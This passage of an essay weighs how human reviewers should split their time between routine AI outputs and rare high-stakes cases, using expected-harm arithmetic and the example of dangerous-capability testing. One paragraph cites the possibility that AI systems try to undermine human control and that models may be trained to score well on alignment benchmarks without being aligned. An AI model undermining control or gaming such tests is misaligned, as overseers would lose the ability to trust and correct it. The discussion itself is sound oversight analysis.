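A figure below 1 means that reviewing hard cases can be the better choice even if errors in them are less harmful than errors in routine ones. The last row quantifies the argument about later correction. If colleagues and customers reliably catch routine mistakes in time, an extra hour of routine review mostly duplicates their work, but it doesn't if the errors go unnoticed.

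The row with a 5-point rise may be realistic for some of the most dramatic risks. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. An extra hour with a bad test may catch almost nothing, which could be a reason to spend less time running such tests and more time inventing better ones, though inventing them is still work on rare scenarios.

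Reviewers can't always shift their time between specialist testing and routine checking. An expert who tests whether a model can help design a pathogen would be wasted on insurance letters, and a claims clerk can't do the expert's job. Different organisations also pay for the two jobs, so a hospital wouldn't gain time to check its AI-drafted messages if an AI developer cancelled its weapons tests. The trade-off is strongest within a single organisation, such as an AI laboratory deciding whether its engineers should read more everyday code or study fewer changes in depth.

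The harm per error is the hardest figure to obtain because it depends heavily on how rare disasters are. Suppose an ordinary error does one unit of harm in both routine and hard outputs, but one hard output in 10,000 contains an error that does 100,000 units. Those 10,000 outputs contain 3,000 errors, so the disaster adds about 33 units to the average harm per error, and reviewing hard outputs prevents far more harm than reviewing routine ones. If the disaster occurs in only one hard output in 10 million, it adds about 0.03 units, and reviewing routine outputs prevents more harm.

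Ordinary review would be a slow way to find out which of these is true. A reviewer who checks two outputs an hour would need 5,000 hours to check 10,000. Even if the error rate is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the batch contains no such error, and the reviewer might not recognise one that was there. Developers therefore have good reason to stage rare scenarios, as long as someone has checked that the test environment isn't connected to the internet.
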